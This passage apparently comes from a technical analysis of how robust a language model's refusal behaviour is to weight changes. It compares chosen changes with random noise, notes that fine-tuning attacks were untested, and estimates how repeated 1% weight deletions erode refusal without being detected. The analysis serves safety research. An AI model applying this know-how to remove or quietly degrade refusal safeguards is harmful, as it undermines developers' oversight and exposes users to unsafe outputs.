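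Spreading also helps against dense changes, but it doesn't remove the advantage of chosen changes over random ones. If the contributing weights are all the same size, both noise and the best chosen change have to be √*m* times as large to remove the signal. The chosen change still shifts the signal √*n* times as much as noise of equal length. Fine-tuning can move many weights in a coordinated way, so it may keep much of this advantage. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test fine-tuning attacks.

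Small losses can also accumulate when developers modify a model repeatedly. After 20 separate deletions of 1% of its weights, a network whose refusal signal depends on one weight has an 18% chance of having lost the signal completely, while a network with 10,000 contributing weights has almost certainly lost about 18% of the signal. A developer who tests refusal after each change would notice a complete loss, but a test with a few hundred requests could easily miss each loss of 1%.
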